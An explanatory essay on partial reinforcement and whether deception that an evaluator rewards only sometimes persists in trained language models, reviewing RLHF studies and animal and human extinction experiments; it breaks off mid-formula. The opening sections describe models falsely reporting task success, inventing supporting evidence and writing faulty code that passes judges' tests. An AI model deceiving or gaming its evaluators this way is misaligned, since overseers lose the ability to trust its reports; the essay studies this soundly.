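# Partial reinforcement and whether intermittently rewarded deception persists in trained AI models

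## Reward schedules, extinction, and how deception comes to be rewarded some of the time

Partial reinforcement is a schedule in which only some instances of a behaviour earn a reward. Psychologists have studied it in animals and people since the 1930s, largely because of the counterintuitive finding that a behaviour rewarded only some of the time often lasts longer after the rewards end than one rewarded every time. The same kind of schedule can arise when developers train AI models. Suppose a language model learning to do programming tasks by trial and error fails to finish some of them and reports that it has finished. Over thousands of tasks, the evaluator, which may be a person or another program, catches most of these false reports but accepts and rewards one in ten. The questions are how often the model will come to give false reports during this training, and how long it will keep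 giving them after the evaluator improves and the rewards end.

### Schedules, strength and persistence

Continuous reinforcement rewards every instance of a behaviour, as when a rat gets a food pellet each time it presses a lever. Partial, or intermittent, reinforcement rewards only some instances, such as one press in four. If the experimenter then stops the pellets, the rat keeps pressing for a while and gradually gives up. Extinction means both this unrewarded phase and the decline of the behaviour during it. The partial reinforcement extinction effect is slower extinction after partial than after continuous reinforcement.

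The strength of a behaviour is how probable or frequent it is while its reward schedule is in force. Its persistence is how long it continues after the reward has stopped or reversed. A behaviour can have one without the other, although in ordinary speech a "strong habit" is both frequent and hard to break. Someone who buys one lottery ticket a month for thirty years without winning has a weak but persistent habit. A strong habit can also end quickly, as when someone who uses the office coffee machine five times a day stops using it the day it breaks.

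In the programming case, the behaviour is a deceptive answer, meaning one that leads the evaluator to a false belief about what the model did or found. Such an answer counts as deceptive whatever produced it inside the model, whether a plan to mislead, a habit of sounding confident, or a stock phrase that usually follows a block of code. The payoff rate is the share of deceptive answers that the evaluator rewards, here one in ten.

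### How training turns reward into probability

Developers commonly train language models on rewards with some form of policy gradient. A model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible answer to a prompt. In each round of training the model produces one or more answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights so that answers with better scores than usual become more probable and answers with worse scores become less so. For a single sampled answer the adjustment is roughly

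Δ log π(y | x) ∝ A(x, y), where A(x, y) = r(x, y) − b(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, r is the reward for that answer, and b is a baseline, a measure of what answers to that prompt usually earn. The advantage A is the difference r − b. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and their average reward is the baseline.

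Suppose a model produces a group of twenty answers to a task it cannot finish. Ten are honest admissions of failure, which get a reward of 0. The other ten are false reports of success. The evaluator accepts one of these and gives it a reward of 1, and the other nine get 0. The group average is 0.05, so the accepted report has an advantage of 0.95, and each of the other nineteen answers, ten honest and nine false, has an advantage of −0.05. Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward the accepted false report and weakly away from each of the other answers.

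The reward for honest answers therefore matters as much as the payoff rate. The reward gap is the average reward of deceptive answers minus that of the honest answers the model would otherwise give. In the group above, it is 0.1. If the evaluator gave 0.2 for a candid admission of failure, the gap would be −0.1, even though false reports would fool the evaluator just as often. The gap also distinguishes two ways in which the rewards for deception can end. The evaluator may stop rewarding false reports while still giving no reward for honest ones, which leaves a gap of zero. Or the developers may change the training so that honest answers receive more reward than deceptive ones, which is a reversal.

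### Three meanings of "rare"

Rewarded deception can be rare because the model rarely tries it, because it rarely works, or because the model rarely has the chance. In three hypothetical training runs of a million tasks each, the evaluator rewards exactly a thousand false reports per run.

| What is rare | Tasks the model fails | False reports it gives | Reports the evaluator rewards | Payoff rate |
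|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| Reward when tried | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Opportunity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |

All three runs produce the same number of rewarded lies, but only the run with the 10% reward rate uses partial reinforcement. In the other two, the evaluator rewards every false report it receives, so the schedule is continuous even though the behaviour is infrequent. Findings about rats on partial schedules therefore do not directly apply to those two runs.

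The runs also raise different concerns. When the model rarely tries a false report, whether training reinforces deception depends largely on chance, because training cannot reinforce an answer the model never gives. Every false report it does give, however, is rewarded. When the model rarely has an opportunity to deceive, it may lie on every task it fails and still look honest on average, because it fails so few.

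An average reward rate can also combine different schedules. Suppose an evaluator believes every false report about code in one programming language and none about code in nine others, with tasks spread evenly over the ten. The average reward rate for false reports is 10%, but for a model that can tell the languages apart, the schedule is continuous reward in one language and no reward in the other nine.

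### Weak dispositions or stubborn ones

One might naturally expect rare rewards to produce weak dispositions. Reward makes a behaviour more probable, so less reward should mean less of the behaviour, and a lie that fails nine times in ten should remain uncommon. On this view, an evaluator that catches most lies already prevents most learned deception, and improving it further helps only modestly.

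Research on animal learning suggests that behavior rewarded only some of the time persists longer after the rewards stop than behavior rewarded every time. A person whose coins vanish into a vending machine gives up after one or two, because the machine has always delivered before, while a person at a slot machine, who is used to losing most coins, may go on for hours after the machine has stopped paying out. If trained models resembled the gambler, an evaluator that was occasionally fooled would reinforce the kind of deception that is hardest to remove later, and a developer might even prefer that the deception had been rewarded every time.

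These two expectations can both be true. The first is about the strength of the behavior and the second is about its persistence, so a model might lie rarely but keep doing so for a very long time. Either expectation could also be false for neural networks, whose training differs from a rat's in several ways.

### Rewarding a lie by accident

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, has argued that training on human feedback can reward a model for lying even if nobody intends it to. Evaluators intend to reward honesty and mostly do, but they have limited time, blind spots and things they would rather hear, so on some tasks a false answer earns more reward than the true one. A model that lies only on those tasks earns more reward on them than a model that is always honest, and does equally well everywhere else. Training therefore favours the model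 that sometimes lies, while the evaluators believe they are rewarding good work.

The argument is most convincing when the model can predict, at least roughly, which lies will go undetected. If it can't, some of its lies will be caught, and whether lying increases its total reward depends on how much reward it loses when they are. In the terms used above, Cotra's policy of lying sometimes is more a case of rare opportunity than of rare reward.

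Much of the concern about AI models fooling their evaluators involves reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers usually train a reward model to imitate human ratings and then train the language model to score well with it. In the AXRP interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons called RLHF one of the main methods for fine-tuning the chatbots of the day. Emmons had co-written a paper on what happens when human evaluators see only part of what the AI did. Emmons said that worry about deceptive AI had long been theoretical, and that the paper was meant to examine how deception might arise in systems people already use.

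In an early experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train models either to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for their choice, or to write a program that solved a set problem. Human judges then had three minutes to assess each answer and ten to assess each program. Training raised the judges' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely made the outputs more correct. The share of wrong answers about the stories that judges accepted rose from 41% to 65% (47% to 70% with a different reward model), and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The models had learned to invent supporting evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that still passed the judges' own tests.

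These shares are the study's closest measure of a reward rate, and they are far above one in ten. They are only approximate because the judges assessed the models before and after training, while an automatic stand-in supplied the reward during training. For the stories, this was a reward model, and for the programs, it was a check on whether they passed the two simplest tests.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a 2026 critique in ICLR Blogposts, found serious faults in the set-up. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When the critics gave both models the whole story, switched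 to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original set-up had produced no gain.

The critics tested this in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges. The truncation also does not explain everything. When the critics restored the truncation but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. ICLR Blogposts accepts that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and notes that this has already happened in production systems that developers optimised for users' feedback. The critique does, however, undermine the claimed size of the effect in ordinary RLHF.

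The corrected experiment still bears on the opening case. In the original set-up, the model usually could not know the right answer, but the format required it to pick one and defend it, so persuasion was nearly the only way to earn more reward. Once the model could find the answer by reading the story, training mostly taught it to do that. A model that has failed a programming task is closer to the original situation, because it cannot earn the reward by honestly succeeding and must choose between admitting the failure and hiding it.

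### Whether finding out is enough

If evaluators are sometimes fooled, the obvious remedy is to detect the deception and stop rewarding it. This remedy came up in a discussion of shard theory, an account of how rewards shape human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes the essay of the same name by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. They hold that values are influences on decisions, or "shards", formed by past rewards and activated by particular contexts. For example, a friend's smile is rewarding, and it strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke.

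A commenter on the essay objected that this looked like RLHF and seemed to share its flaws. If an act deceives people into giving the same feedback they would give to kind or useful behaviour, the feedback will strengthen whatever led to the act. The commenter mentioned a robot gripper that appeared to pick up an object by placing its hand in front of the camera. The commenter guessed that people do not suffer badly from this problem because they cannot reliably deceive one another.

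One of the essay's authors replied that a reward strengthens whatever computation produced the answer, which need not have anything to do with deceiving. For example, a model that falsely claims to have saved someone's life may have been seeking approval, or may have been continuing a familiar kind of text. The reader largely agreed, and said the worry was only that the model would do similar things again. The author also replied that if an AI keeps repeating such a claim, people will find out and stop rewarding it. The exception would be an AI that had planned the deception, but that AI would already be deceptive in a much worse way.

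The reply that evaluators will find out depends on the behaviour then extinguishing. Evaluators have to notice the false claim and stop rewarding it, and the model has to stop making it. The author argued for none of these steps at length, and the last is a claim about persistence. If evaluators miss the false claim one time in ten, a claim that used to be rewarded at every repetition is still rewarded at a tenth of them. This is a change from continuous to partial reinforcement rather than extinction, and in animals a history of partial reinforcement tends to make later extinction slow.

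There is some reason to expect unrewarded behaviour to fade. In a March 2023 interview with Cotra for 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin suggested that structures in a neural network that do nothing to increase reward should gradually decay as other structures take over their neurons. Cotra largely agreed, and compared the process to forgetting things one has learned but never uses. On this account, decay depends on other learning that competes for the same neurons, so the decay would stop when training stops. The account also does not establish whether a lie that worked one time in ten fades faster or more slowly than a lie that always worked.

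## What the experiments with animals and people found

Lloyd Humphreys published an early and influential comparison of partial and continuous reinforcement in 1939, using the human eyeblink. A puff of air to the eye makes a person blink, and if a signal regularly comes just before the puff, the person starts to blink at the signal. Some of Humphreys's subjects got the puff after every signal, and others got it after a random half of the signals. When the puffs stopped, the people who had received them half the time kept blinking at the signal for longer than those who had received them every time.

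This looked paradoxical because psychologists traditionally held that each reinforcement strengthens a response, each omission weakens it, and a stronger response takes longer to extinguish. Hilton described this view in a 1960s doctoral thesis, *Partial Reinforcement of a Conditioned Emotional Response*. On those assumptions, mixing in omissions could only make a response less durable. Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, still describe the effect as a challenge to any theory in which responding simply reflects the strength of a learned association.

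Humphreys used classical conditioning, in which the puff follows the signal whatever the person does. Most later researchers used instrumental conditioning, in which the reward depends on the animal's behaviour, such as pressing a lever or running down an alley. *Affective–associative two-process theory* lists Mowrer and Jones, Grosslight and Child, and Jenkins and Rigby among those who established the effect in the 1940s and 1950s. By 1950 Jenkins and Stanley could state it as a general rule, which Gore (1966) called one of the more firmly established generalisations in psychology. Jenkins and Stanley attached an important condition, that the experimenter measure the behaviour in single responses.

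### A runway experiment

A runway is a straight alley with a start box at one end and a goal box, which may contain food, at the other. Researchers usually measure how long the animal takes to get from the start box to the goal box. *Individual differences in proactive interference in rats (Rattus Norvegicus)* describes a typical procedure. For three days the rats explored the alley with food scattered in the goal box. On each of the next ten days, every rat made two runs, five or six minutes apart. The experimenter put the rat in the start box, raised the doors after ten seconds, and shut the rat in the goal box for ten seconds once it arrived. The rat found food on 11 of the 20 runs, in an irregular order. For example, it found food on both runs of the first day and on neither run of the third.

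All of those rats were on a partial schedule, because the researchers wanted to compare individuals. Comparing schedules also requires a continuously rewarded group, which can't match the partial group in both runs and rewards. An animal that finds food on half of 60 runs gets 30 rewards. A continuously rewarded animal gets 60 rewards if it makes 60 runs, and it reaches 30 rewards after only 30 runs. Either difference might affect extinction.

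Papini, Penagos-Corzo and Pérez-Acosta (2019), in *Avian Emotions*, describe a runway experiment in which pigeons made one run a day. One group, the partial group, received a large food reward on half of its runs. A second group received the large reward on every run and made as many runs as the partial group. A third also received it on every run, but made only enough runs to match the partial group's number of rewards. A fourth received a small reward on every run. When the food stopped, the partial group took longer to give up running than either group that had always received the large reward. Neither the number of runs nor the number of rewards can explain this difference, which leaves the schedule itself as the explanation. Because the runs were a day apart, it is also unlikely that the birds were still reacting to an immediate after-effect of the previous run.

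### Children and students

Segers, Beckers and colleagues (2018), in *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children*, tested 87 children aged 6 to 10. On each trial, a computer showed two pictures in turn, each a moon or a sun, and the child had to press the matching buttons in reverse order. They had to work out this rule from the coins they earned. A correct answer always earned a coin for 39 children, and earned one 60% of the time for the other 48. The coins stopped after 120 trials, and the children continued for 80 more.

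During training the continuous group answered about 75% of trials correctly, against 66% for the partial group. In extinction the continuous group fell by about 24 percentage points to 51%, while the partial group fell by 7 points to 59%. The difference in extinction remained when Segers and colleagues adjusted for how well each child was doing at the end of training. It was modest compared with the variation among the children, whose scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 20 points. On half the trials the computer showed the same picture twice, so a child who copied the order instead of reversing it would still be right half the time. The continuous group's average of 51% may therefore mean that many of its children had stopped using the reversal rule altogether.

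In *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, Hochman and Erev (2013) compared how much partial reinforcement increases a behavior during extinction with how much it reduces that behavior during training. In their first experiment, 24 students chose between two unmarked buttons 200 times for small amounts of money. One button always paid 8 points. The other, the target, paid an average of 9 for the first 100 trials. In the continuous condition it paid exactly 9 every time, and in the partial condition it paid 17 on half the trials and 1 on the rest. The two schedules therefore paid the same on average, whereas in most earlier experiments partial reinforcement also reduced the total reward. For the last 100 trials, the extinction phase, the target button paid 1 point in both conditions.

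In training, students on the continuous schedule chose the target button 92% of the time, and those on the partial schedule 68%. In extinction, after the target button's payoff dropped, the figures were 3% and 6%. The partial schedule's 3-point advantage in extinction was much smaller than its 24-point deficit in training, and over the whole experiment students on that schedule chose the target button less often, 36% of the time against 48%. However, the second phase was harsher than ordinary extinction because the other button still paid eight times as much, which gave the students a strong additional reason to switch.

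A second experiment, with 49 students, tested how much this alternative mattered. When the steady button gave 5 points, the partial schedule again lowered the overall share of target choices, from 50% to 34%. When it gave 2 points, the partial schedule raised the share from 51% to 58%. With the poorer alternative, partial reinforcement reduced target choices less during training and increased them more during extinction.

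### Why tree planters did not benefit

Workplace studies have mostly failed to find that partial reinforcement makes good habits last, though textbooks have often recommended it for that purpose. Yukl, Latham and Pursell reported in 1976 that tree planters were less productive when they received a bonus only some of the time. Field researchers have found such losses even where the partial schedule paid more on average.

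Hochman and Erev offer two reasons. The first is that laboratory researchers usually look at what happens after the rewards stop, while an employer cares about output over the whole period, and the bonus is in force for most of that time, so the partial schedule's disadvantage during training counts for more. The second is that planting trees is hard physical work and taking it easy is an attractive alternative, so the planters resembled the students whose other button paid well.

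Hochman and Erev explain both the loss and the gain with a model they call contingent sampling. In this model, a person recalls earlier occasions that followed the same recent run of outcomes and picks whatever paid best then. The model fitted the students best when the run was four trials long. With wins and losses equally likely, each of the 16 possible runs of four comes up about six times in 100 training trials. Those six memories may by chance be mostly losses, which leads some students on the partial schedule to avoid the target button even though it is the better one.

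In extinction, every run soon consists of four losses. A student from the continuous condition never saw that run in training, so the only memories that match it are of further losses, and the student switches almost at once. A student from the partial condition might have seen the run six times in training, followed by a win on four of them. The average in those memories is (4 × 17 + 2 × 1) / 6, or about 11.7 points, which is more than the steady button's 8, so the student stays. Each new loss lowers the average, and after four it is 7.4, so the student switches. If the steady button gave only 2 points, the same student would stay for nearly 60 losses.

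The model has some independent support, because Hochman and Erev fitted it to the first experiment and then used it to predict the second. It correctly predicted that the overall effect of partial reinforcement would change sign when the alternative became poor enough. A standard learning model that had fitted the first experiment slightly better predicted little difference between the schedules. The set-up limits how far the result carries over, because after every choice the students also saw what the other button would have paid, so they kept learning about the target button even when they avoided it. In most real situations, people have to try something to find out whether it still works.

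### Absent and reversed effects

The experiments described so far compared separate groups. When the same animal experiences both schedules, each with its own signal, the result is often the opposite. Crawford, Steirn and Pavlik (1985) noted this pattern in earlier work before testing Japanese quail with both designs. *Partial reinforcement effects in Pavlovian (CER) conditioning (1977)*, a Virginia Tech study, found it in rats that had learned to fear two signals, one on a continuous schedule and the other on a 50% schedule. The rats' fear of the continuous signal lasted longer, as measured by how much each signal interrupted their lever pressing.

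Other researchers have found the usual effect within single animals. Robert Rescorla found it in pigeons in 1999, and Seitz and colleagues cite several replications with rats. They also found it in their own four pigeons, which pecked at a key for grain while a coloured rectangle signalled either continuous reward or reward on a quarter of trials. Repetition may account for some of the disagreement. Seitz and colleagues discuss John Nevin's experiment, which put pigeons through repeated cycles of training and extinction on two keys, one of which gave continuous reward during training. The first few days gave a small effect in the usual direction, but Seitz and colleagues read the results from days 75 to 125 as a reversal. An animal that has been through dozens of extinctions has had plenty of time to learn to recognise the end of continuous reward, and to learn that the rewards will come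 back.

The effect of partial reinforcement also differs between species. In *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?*, Muzio, Pistone Creydt and colleagues (2011) trained toads to travel down a runway to sit in water, which toads absorb through their skin. In the group's earlier experiments, toads that reached water on every daily run learned faster than toads on a partial schedule and extinguished more slowly. In 2011, the partial group found water on some runs and a slightly salty solution, which neither hydrated nor dried them, on others. Extinction was then about the same for both schedules. The researchers conclude that toads may form habits whose strength depends directly on how much reward they have received, whereas rats learn to expect a particular reward and react when it fails to appear.

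The spacing of trials can matter as much as the species. Papini and colleagues report that toads show the usual effect when runs are 15 seconds apart, but not when they are 300 seconds apart. With short gaps, some trace of the last outcome may remain when the next run begins. Rats and pigeons show the effect even with a day between runs, so a longer-lasting process must produce it in them, and that process may differ between the two species. A sedative-type drug that eliminates the effect in rats only delayed it in pigeons, while nicotine, which strengthens it in rats, eliminated it in pigeons.

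The findings differ even between rats and mice. A partial schedule normally gives less reward per minute of signal. In *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025) removed that difference by adjusting how long the signals lasted. For example, a 10-second signal that brings sugar half the time gives the same reward per second as a 20-second signal that always brings it. With the rates matched, mice extinguished equally fast after partial and continuous reinforcement. An earlier study with rats also matched the rates but found slower extinction after partial reinforcement.

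The effect of reward size depends on the schedule. When every trial is rewarded, rats given large rewards extinguish faster (stop responding sooner once rewards end) than rats given small ones. The textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction* adds that more continuously rewarded trials can also speed extinction. According to *Reward magnitude and instrumental responses*, Wagner found in 1961 that larger rewards on a partial schedule instead made rats run more vigorously and persist for longer. Toads and pigeons differ from rats in that they extinguished more slowly after large continuous rewards than after small ones.

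Persistence also depends on how much the learner wants the reward when it stops. In *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction*, Lambert, Hayward and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier experiment, in which 69 adults with disabilities rolled a die to earn snacks or a favourite sound. Those who had received only one reward just before the rewards stopped were more likely to persist than those who had received nearly as many as they wanted. The difference was greater for people on thin schedules, which required many rolls per reward.

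Experimenters have also varied the order of the two schedules, with mixed results. Segers and colleagues cite work by Sangha and colleagues in which snails given continuous and then partial reinforcement formed a memory that resisted extinction. But when Hilton trained rats to fear a signal, extra continuous trials before the partial schedule eliminated the added persistence from partial reinforcement. Hilton also reviews an experiment on dogs' heart rates in which the continuous period came after the partial one. Most of the added persistence seemed to survive, although the difference just missed statistical significance.

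### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Some of these disagreements are partly about how to measure persistence. Suppose one rat got food for every lever press in training and another for one press in four, and that in the last five minutes of training the first pressed 100 times and the second 60. In five successive five-minute blocks of extinction, the first rat presses 80, 50, 30, 15 and 5 times, and the second presses 54, 48, 40, 30 and 20 times. The first rat is more persistent if one counts presses in the first two blocks, but the second is more persistent if one counts total presses or compares each rat's presses with its own rate at the end of training.

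| Measure | Every press rewarded | One press in four rewarded | More persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses in the first two blocks | 130 | 102 | Continuous |
| Presses in all five blocks | 180 | 192 | Partial |
| First block with fewer than 10 presses | Fifth | Not reached | Partial |
| Second block as a share of the training rate | 50% | 80% | Partial |
| Expected rewards missed | 180 | 48 | Continuous |

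The last row makes the largest difference. At one reward per four presses, 192 unrewarded presses amount to only 48 missing rewards, so the second rat stopped after far fewer missing rewards than the first. The condition that Jenkins and Stanley attached to their rule therefore matters. Counting single presses and counting missing rewards are both correct, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two rats. Counting presses is natural for someone who has to live with the behaviour, while counting missing rewards is natural for someone who wants to know how much evidence the animal needed.

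Comparing each animal with its own starting rate has a different problem. Hilton discusses an experiment in which Fitzgerald trained dogs to salivate at a signal on schedules of 100%, 50% and 25%. The 100% group lost a larger percentage of its response in extinction, and Fitzgerald counted this as a partial reinforcement extinction effect. But the dogs on the partial schedules never salivated more than the 100% group during extinction. The 100% group had started higher, and may have fallen faster only because it had further to fall.

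A pigeon experiment by Seitz and colleagues raises a related doubt. During training, the birds had to stop and eat after each rewarded peck, so they had more time to peck once the grain stopped. On the first day of extinction, they pecked in a burst at the key that had always produced grain, but not at the key on the ordinary partial schedule. Seitz and colleagues expressed each later day's pecking as a proportion of the first day's, so the burst made the later decline on the continuous schedule look steeper. They acknowledge that the effect they observed was largely due to this burst.

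Hilton's proposed standard avoids most of these problems. The clearest evidence is a crossover, in which the partial group responds less than the continuous group at the end of training but more in extinction, because a difference in starting level cannot produce that pattern. It is also good evidence if the two groups start extinction at the same level and the partial group keeps responding longer. If the partial group was already ahead in training, its lead in extinction may have nothing to do with the schedule. The children and the students both crossed over, so both experiments meet the strictest test for a real effect, though the effect was small among the students.

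Partial reinforcement also doesn't always weaken a response during training. Brogden found in 1939 that dogs learned to lift a leg at a signal about equally well on reinforcement schedules from 20% to 100%. In an experiment summarised by the Behaviorist Book Club, 22 rats ran in a black alley with partial reinforcement and a white one with continuous reinforcement. They set off and ran faster in the black alley, and were slower there only in the last step into the goal box. Still, partial reinforcement usually weakens a response during training and often, though less dependably, makes it more persistent afterwards.

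## Explanations in which the learner cannot tell that reward has stopped

Several explanations of the partial reinforcement extinction effect hold that a partially rewarded animal persists because extinction resembles its training. A rat that found food on only half its training runs has seen an empty goal box many times, so another one gives it little evidence that reward has stopped, whereas a rat that found food on every run has never seen an empty box before extinction begins. These explanations disagree about what the animal remembers and what finally makes it stop.

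### The discrimination hypothesis

Mowrer and Jones proposed the simplest version in the 1940s. In their account, which *Resistance to Extinction* calls discrimination theory, extinction means learning to distinguish the present situation, where responding brings no reward, from training, where it did. The animal compares its general impression of training with what is happening now, and stops responding once the two look different enough. Partial reinforcement makes training look more like extinction, so the animal takes longer to notice the change. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* restates the idea using computer models that infer hidden states, in which partial reward makes training and extinction harder to distinguish.

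In 1945 Mowrer and Jones also proposed a more specific explanation of lever pressing, the response-unit hypothesis. *The Role of Response-Unit Formation in the Operant Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, a thesis held at McMaster University, describes it. If food follows a sequence of presses, the whole sequence becomes a single unit of behaviour. For a rat that used to get food for every fourth press, four unrewarded presses then count as one unrewarded response. On this view, the rat appears more persistent largely because its presses are counted individually instead of as sequences, and it does not have to notice anything. The idea is plausible for rapid pressing, but rats and pigeons that make only one run a day also show the effect, and it is hard to see how they could treat several days of running as one act.

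The discrimination hypothesis also has problems. If persistence depended only on whether the learner noticed the change, a stretch of continuous reward just before extinction should make the change obvious and remove the persistence added by partial reward. In the experiment on dogs' heart rates that Hilton reviewed, most of the added persistence seemed to remain.

Another test reverses the order, so that an animal first meets a signal without any reward and is then rewarded on a partial or continuous schedule. The partial schedule should seem more like the unrewarded phase than the continuous one does, so that phase should affect learning on the two schedules differently. *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Sydney, reports that it had no effect on the speed of learning under either schedule. Similarity therefore does not appear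 to have the same effect when reward starts as it may have when reward stops.

### Capaldi's sequential theory

In 1966 Capaldi proposed an explanation based on a specific memory instead of a general impression. An animal starts each trial remembering how the last one or the last few turned out, and this memory is part of the situation it responds to, like a light or a tone. If food then arrives, the memory becomes a cue for responding. So the memory of going without food can become a signal to keep responding, if food has sometimes followed it.

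Suppose a rat makes six training runs and finds food on three of them.

| Run | Outcome | What the rat remembers as it starts | Memory that becomes a cue for running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food | Nothing yet | |
| 2 | No food | Food last time | |
| 3 | No food | One miss | |
| 4 | Food | Two misses in a row | Two misses |
| 5 | No food | Food last time | |
| 6 | Food | One miss | One miss |

The food now stops from run 7 onward, so the rat starts run 8 remembering one miss and run 9 remembering two. Food has followed both memories before, so the rat runs. It starts run 10 remembering three misses, which is new but similar to two, so it still runs, perhaps a little less readily. With each further miss, the memory becomes less like any that has preceded food, and the rat runs less and less readily.

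A second rat found food on all six runs, so it has never learned to run while remembering a miss. From run 8 onwards its situation is unfamiliar, and it keeps running only because that situation resembles the old one.

In this theory, persistence depends on the order of trials as well as the proportion rewarded. If a rat always finds food on its first three runs of the day and none on the last three, and forgets the unrewarded runs overnight, it never finds food while remembering an unrewarded run. It should therefore gain no extra persistence, even though half its runs were unrewarded. If the unrewarded runs came first, the rat would learn that food can follow three of them in a row.

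Some evidence for the theory comes from forgetting. Rescorla reported in 2007 that a delay can undo the reduction in responding that a partial schedule causes, which suggests that the animal's memory of the unrewarded trials has faded. *Delaying extinction weakens the partial reinforcement extinction effect* (2022) followed up this finding and reported that a delay before extinction reduced persistence, as expected if persistence depends on remembering those trials.

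Rescorla's 1999 experiment with pigeons is harder to explain. He mixed trials with a continuously rewarded signal and trials with a partially rewarded one in the same session, so the birds sometimes earned food under the continuous signal just after an unrewarded trial with the other. According to the theory, the memory of an unrewarded trial should then have become a cue for pecking under both signals, and pecking should have extinguished equally fast under both. It nevertheless extinguished more slowly under the partially rewarded signal. The theory could still explain this result if the birds remember the last outcome for each signal separately, rather than only the latest outcome overall.

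Seitz and colleagues prefer a different explanation, which does not depend on memory of sequences. They propose that each rewarded peck strengthens a tendency to peck at a signal, and each unrewarded peck strengthens a separate tendency to hold back, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. After continuous reward, the tendency to hold back is at zero when extinction begins, so it grows fast. After partial reward, it is already well developed, so each further unrewarded peck adds little to it and pecking declines slowly.

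To test this, Seitz and colleagues trained pigeons with two signals, each rewarded with grain on a quarter of trials. For one signal, they removed the pecking key on every unrewarded trial, so the birds never pecked without reward. Capaldi's theory implies added persistence for both signals, because the birds remember the unrewarded trials either way. Only the signal with the key always present produced added persistence. Seitz and colleagues take this as support for their own account, but also discuss alternative explanations.

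Jiao and Harris (2024), in *Learning about trial sequences disrupts the partial reinforcement extinction effect*, call Capaldi's sequential theory largely successful, but their main finding fits it poorly. According to the theory, the effect comes from learning that runs of unrewarded trials lead to reward. In their classical conditioning experiments, however, learning about sequences disrupted the effect.

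### How many misses should it take?

A learner could also treat the end of reward as a question of evidence. Suppose a behaviour used to earn a reward with probability *p*, independently each time. If the old schedule is still running, the probability of *n* misses in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If reward has stopped, the probability is 1. The misses therefore favour the conclusion that reward has stopped by

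1 / (1 − *p*)^*n* to 1.

A learner that quits when this ratio reaches 100 to 1 needs the following numbers of misses.

| Probability of reward in training | Misses needed | Rewards it would have expected in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 4.6 |

When reward comes with probability *p* = 0.5, six misses in a row give a ratio of 64 to 1 in favor of reward having stopped, and a seventh raises it to 128 to 1. At *p* = 0.1, each miss multiplies the ratio by only about 1.11, so the learner needs 44 misses to pass 100 to 1.

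The number of unrewarded responses rises steeply as rewards become rarer, but the number of expected rewards that fail to appear hardly changes, levelling off at about 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100). A learner on a thin schedule goes on responding much longer without being more stubborn, because it takes longer to miss the same number of expected rewards.

Under continuous reward, a single miss is enough to show that the schedule has changed, because the old schedule never produced one. Real animals do not quit after one empty goal box. But a cautious learner would also allow for an occasional failure, because no finite run of successes can prove that a reward is certain. If it put the probability of reward at 0.9, it would need two misses to conclude that reward had stopped.

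The calculation also ignores what the learner believed beforehand. If it thought the odds were 1,000 to 1 against reward having stopped, it would need evidence of 100,000 to 1 to end up 100 to 1 in favour. That takes 17 misses at *p* = 0.5 and 110 at *p* = 0.1. Greater initial confidence that reward continues lengthens persistence on both schedules, but the large difference between them remains.

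### Rate-estimation theory

Gallistel and Gibbon's rate-estimation theory, published in 2000, uses similar reasoning but measures reward over time. *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning* explains that, in this theory, an animal stores how long it has spent in the presence of a signal and how many rewards it has received in that time. Dividing the number of rewards by the time gives a rate of reward. In extinction, the animal compares the time without reward with the rate it expected, and stops responding when it is sure enough that the rate has fallen.

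Gallistel (2025), in *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, points out that if rewards arrive at random moments, there is no particular moment at which one fails to arrive. The animal therefore cannot count missed rewards, but it can notice that an unusually long time has passed since the last reward.

The theory's main success is explaining how much partial reinforcement slows extinction. Gallistel cites an experiment by Gibbon and colleagues on autoshaping, a procedure in which pigeons come to peck at a lit key because food follows the light. When only one light in ten had brought food in training, extinction took ten times as many unrewarded lights as after continuous reward, so the pigeons missed about the same number of expected rewards in both cases. Theories in which each unrewarded trial weakens an association predict faster extinction after partial reinforcement, because the association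 should be weaker to begin with.

The pigeons were much slower than the ideal learner in the table, however. *Acquisition and Extinction in Autoshaping* (Kakade and Dayan, 2002) reports that about 50 expected rewards had to be omitted before the birds' pecking fell to half its earlier rate. One reason may be that the birds, unlike the ideal learner, did not know the earlier probability of reward exactly and had no particular alternative to test it against.

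Gallistel's later version of the theory allows for this. The brain keeps a time-stamped record of events and repeatedly compares its earlier estimates of the reward probability with its current one. If the gap between them becomes large enough, the brain marks the point at which the change occurred and bases new estimates only on what happened afterwards. For a change at the end of training, the measure of the gap is

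*N*ₑ × [*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))].

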